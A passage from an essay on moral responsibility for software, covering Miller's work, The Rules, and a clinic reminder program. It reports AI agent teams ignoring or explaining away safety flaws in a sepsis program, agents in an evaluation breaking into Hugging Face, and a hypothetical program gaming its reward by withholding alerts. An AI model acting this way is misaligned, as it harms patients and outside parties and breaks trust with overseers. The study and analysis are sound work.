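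An abundance of responsibility seems closer to the truth in the clinic's case. The developer chose what the program would learn from, a manager approved it, and the clinic relied on it without a backup. Matthias could reply that each fault may be very small, and that even together they may not amount to the blame people feel is due for a death. And if everyone involved took reasonable care, listing more people will not reveal a fault.

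### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving the same tasks to an AI agent working alone and to the same kind of agent in a network. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 artificial patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100.

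The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that kept within it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

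The basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same language model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders could not message each other, but they shared a set of files. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models from the AI company Anthropic, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The pattern did not hold across the other tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a single agent's good behaviour does not reliably predict how a team of them will behave.

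Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in the teams were less likely to test whether the combined program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. As in the pager example, each agent could complete its own part correctly while the combined program remained dangerous.

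The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not close it on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Teams reliably returned to the single agent's range only when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone and appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file.

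These results describe the agents' behaviour and do not show that the agents had any moral responsibility that could be diffused. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose the single agent as their standard of good conduct. Someone who cared more about the budget might prefer the team's program, although that preference is hard to defend when a missed case is fatal.

The experiment does little to support the idea that the network itself is a moral agent. The team's choices changed when people reorganised it, even though the underlying model stayed the same. If a hospital used a team like this, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever divided the work into eight parts and gave nobody the job of checking the whole.

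## Miller's later work on who answers for computing artifacts

In 2005 Miller and Larson thought that a program's ability to learn might be a sign of some form of moral agency. Miller was more sceptical in two 2008 papers. Both were replies to Floridi and Sanders, who count some programs as moral agents without holding them responsible for anything, and both kept the focus on the people behind the software.

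### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Miller, Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They approach the question through the table that controls an agent, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. We can think of such a table as a list of what the agent does in each situation. The clinic's reminder program might have one with three rows:

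| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A dose is due | Send an alert |
| A nurse dismisses the alert | Send it again after five minutes |
| A nurse dismisses the third alert | Page the supervisor |

If the table is unmodifiable, the program follows these rows for as long as it runs. If the table is modifiable, the program can change part of it, perhaps by lengthening the five-minute wait when the ward is busy. If the table is fully modifiable, the program can rewrite any row, including the first, and might learn to send no alert for a dose due during a shift change.

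A nurse who sees only the alerts may not be able to tell which kind of table the program has, but the designer can. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that, from the designer's view, an agent with an unmodifiable table is clearly different from a human. They conclude that it is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if a program with a fully modifiable table met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, they think its designer would keep "strong moral responsibility". "Strong" is slightly weaker than "full", which leaves room for someone else, and perhaps even the program, to share responsibility.

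Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi’s Philosophy of Technology*, summarises their position as saying that artificial agents add significantly to a designer's responsibilities, because the relation between what the user sees and what the designer sees becomes more complicated. Miller and Larson had already said that the engineer's burden grows as software learns. The tables make the designer's choices easier to see. For example, the designer let the reminder program rewrite its first row, but could have locked that row and let the program adjust only the wait.

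The designer may still object that nobody controlled what the program later wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts hold people responsible only if they had some control over the outcome, could have known the possible consequences and acted freely. The designer of a fully modifiable table acted freely but seems to have lacked much of that control and knowledge.

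Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), answers this protest with the example of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one. The program learns which technique works best on which kind of machine, so in time neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks their ignorance makes no difference, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to, and people who release something they do not fully understand are taking a risk. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) argues similarly that if the responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because people decided to deploy machines without knowing how they would behave, not because the machines are complex.

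Johnson's example is easy because the program was meant to break into computers. The reminder program has a harmless purpose, so the designer's blame depends largely on whether the risk was reasonable. Suppose that nurses using paper charts missed ten doses a month, and that the learning program, after careful trials, reduced this to one. Releasing it was the right decision, and it would be harsh to blame the designer for the one missed dose. But the designer should still explain to the patient what happened and lock the first row. The claim that designers always keep strong responsibility is easier to accept if that responsibility includes duties to explain and repair, and does not always mean heavy blame.

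In a chapter of Demir's book, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic finds the conclusion about designers unsurprising. People have free will and still share responsibility with others in the systems they belong to, and a program with something like free will would be no more autonomous than a person. This is a good reason to think the program's autonomy would not automatically excuse its designer, but that autonomy might still reduce the designer's responsibility. A driving instructor may be largely responsible for a learner's crash during a lesson, but hardly for one ten years later. If a program could reconsider its aims as thoroughly as an adult can, its designer might have the same excuse as the instructor.

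### Keeping computers tied to people

Johnson's 2006 paper is also background to the other reply to Floridi and Sanders. Johnson takes five conditions for an action from contemporary philosophy. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. It must do something outwardly, its mental states must cause that outward event, and the event must have an effect. The effect must be on someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, when a program switches off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event that harms a patient.

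According to Johnson, computers lack the intention to act. In one example, John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Johnson explains the difference by saying that only John formed the intention to act, and traces that intention to his freedom.

Johnson does not think this makes computers morally neutral. If a child steps on a landmine years after a battle, nobody intended to kill that child, but designers made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to lay it. Computers, too, behave as they do because people designed them and use them, so Johnson wants us to judge the designer, the artifact and the user together.

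The argument that computers cannot be moral agents is less secure. Johnson considers programs whose behaviour is not fully determined and says we cannot know whether they are free in the way humans are. That is a reason to leave the question open, yet Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Anyone who thinks the human mind is entirely physical can also reply that inspecting John's neurons one at a time would not reveal his intention. Failing to find an intention in a computer's circuits therefore proves little.

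In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) argue that computer systems are not moral agents because they cannot be separated from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. This is a strong reply to anyone who talks about the reminder program as if nobody had built it, but it is a less convincing reason to deny that the program is an agent. An employee also depends on an organisation and learned most of their skills from other people, and we still think the employee acts. But when a patient asks who should answer for a missed dose, the argument only needs to show that the designer and the clinic are still involved, whether or not the program is an agent.

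### The Rules

The Rules put this emphasis on people into a form that others could sign. Philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began drafting them at the 2010 workshop, and by 2011, according to Miller, 50 people had helped. In 2012 Miller, Grodzinsky and Wolf published an analysis of version 27, which more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. Unlike the professional code Miller wrote about in the 1990s, The Rules do not belong to any organisation, and ordinary computer users can sign them.

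The five rules, in paraphrase, are:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with those who knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system, which is the artifact together with the people, customs, laws and institutions around it.
2. Sharing responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". Nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people take part. Each person is answerable for the artifact's behaviour, and for its effects after deployment, as far as that person could reasonably foresee them.
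3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. People can design, develop, deploy or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical systems to which it belongs.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or those systems, whether openly or by implication.

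The 2005 paper was about the duties of software engineers, while The Rules also cover users, managers and salespeople. The Rules leave out the question that Miller and Larson began with, whether a program could ever be a moral agent. All five rules are about people, and someone can accept them without answering that question.

Under Rule 2, a program's makers do not divide a fixed total of blame. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the causes software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and poor investigation of accident reports. Under Rule 2, the discovery that the Therac-25's testers had been careless too would give investigators more people to question, but it would not excuse the programmers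 or anyone else.

The words "simply because" allow other people's work to have some effect on a person's responsibility. A programmer who passes code to a competent test team can reasonably expect the team to catch some mistakes, unless the programmer knows that the team has no time to test. Compensation also differs from blame because, if a court awards a family a fixed sum, whatever one company pays reduces what the others owe.

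Under Rule 2, what is "foreseeable" depends on the person, so a junior programmer is not blamed for a danger that only the manager could have known about. This does not protect a manager who avoids reading the test reports, because the standard is what the manager could reasonably have foreseen, and someone making the effort that Rule 4 requires would have read them.

What people can reasonably foresee also changes with experience. When computer worms were new, a programmer released one on the internet as an experiment, and it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today, though it is less clear that he was negligent at the time. Developers of learning software might once have had a similar excuse, but in 2005 Miller and Larson told them to think about what their programs would become.

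The Rules do not specify how precisely someone must be able to foresee an effect. Hardly anyone could have predicted that the reminder program would stop sending alerts at the change of shift. But if its developer had rewarded it for the share of alerts that nurses acknowledged, the developer could have predicted that it might start withholding some. The developer has much less of an excuse for failing to foresee this general tendency than for failing to foresee the exact rule the program learned. Whether the developer could foresee the general tendency seems the fairer test, because foreseeing it would have been enough to justify a safeguard.

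Miller, Grodzinsky and Wolf hold the developers of quantum computers morally responsible for the foreseeable threat these machines pose to encrypted messages, but they do not conclude that nobody should build such computers. They suggest curtailing a project, or at least managing it more carefully, when it carries a large risk of serious harm.

Users can also do things that no developer expected. Miller, Grodzinsky and Wolf think that anyone who plans to use an artifact for an unintended purpose should ask its creator for advice. They also discuss software that floods websites with messages until the sites become almost unusable. Attackers usually install it on other people's computers without the owners' knowledge, and under Rule 3 the attackers are responsible. In 2010, however, after several financial companies cut ties with WikiLeaks, WikiLeaks supporters installed such software themselves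 and let the organisers direct it at the companies' websites. Because these supporters knowingly gave up control of their computers, Miller and his colleagues hold them responsible under Rule 3. By the same reasoning, knowingly giving up control to a program does not free a designer from responsibility for what it does.

### Whether a robot made an ethical decision

Miller later returned to the way researchers describe their machines. In *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) examine the publicity about an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole. They accept that computing systems make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options, but hold that an ethical decision must be part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. They conclude that it was misleading to suggest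 this robot had made ethical decisions.

Suppose two figures are heading for a hole and a robot has time to reach only one. Its program compares the distances and sends it to the nearer figure. A lifeguard might make the same choice, but would probably ask afterwards whether the other swimmer had been in more danger. If the robot's program is fixed, it will go to the nearer figure again next time, even if this rescue went badly.

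A robot that learns is harder to classify. With practice it might save more of the figures, but perhaps only because it had become better at judging speed and distance. To decide whether it had gained ethical expertise, we would need to know how that differs from being good at rescues. The requirement also fits some human decisions poorly. A dying man who confesses to a crime so that an innocent prisoner can go free has surely made an ethical decision, although he will have no chance to learn from it. Miller and his colleagues could answer that he is using expertise he developed earlier in life.

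Careless descriptions can do harm whichever definition is right. If a hospital believes that a robot makes ethical decisions, its staff may leave the robot alone with patients they would otherwise watch. A manufacturer that encouraged this belief would break Rule 5. Technology and Society gives a similar warning about the word "autonomous". A military drone may be autonomous in that it can take off and land by itself, which is very different from choosing its own targets in combat. People who confuse the two may wrongly conclude that its operators are less responsible for what it does.

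### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

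The Rules offer one way to think about the case, though they are not law and cannot settle the lawsuit. Under Rule 2, the large number of agents and people involved does not reduce the responsibility of anyone who built the agents or set up the evaluation. Each person is answerable for what they could reasonably have foreseen, so an engineer who knew of a weakness in the safeguards would be more responsible than a colleague who could not have known.

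As with the reminder program, how predictable the effect was depends on how precisely we describe it. It would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would join an attack on this particular company, but much easier to predict that agents working on hacking tasks might attack outside computers if nothing reliably stopped them. That general danger was enough to call for strong safeguards, so OpenAI could not excuse itself merely by showing that nobody expected the agents to choose Hugging Face. It would have a better defence if it could show that its safeguards were reasonable given what its staff knew before the evaluation began.
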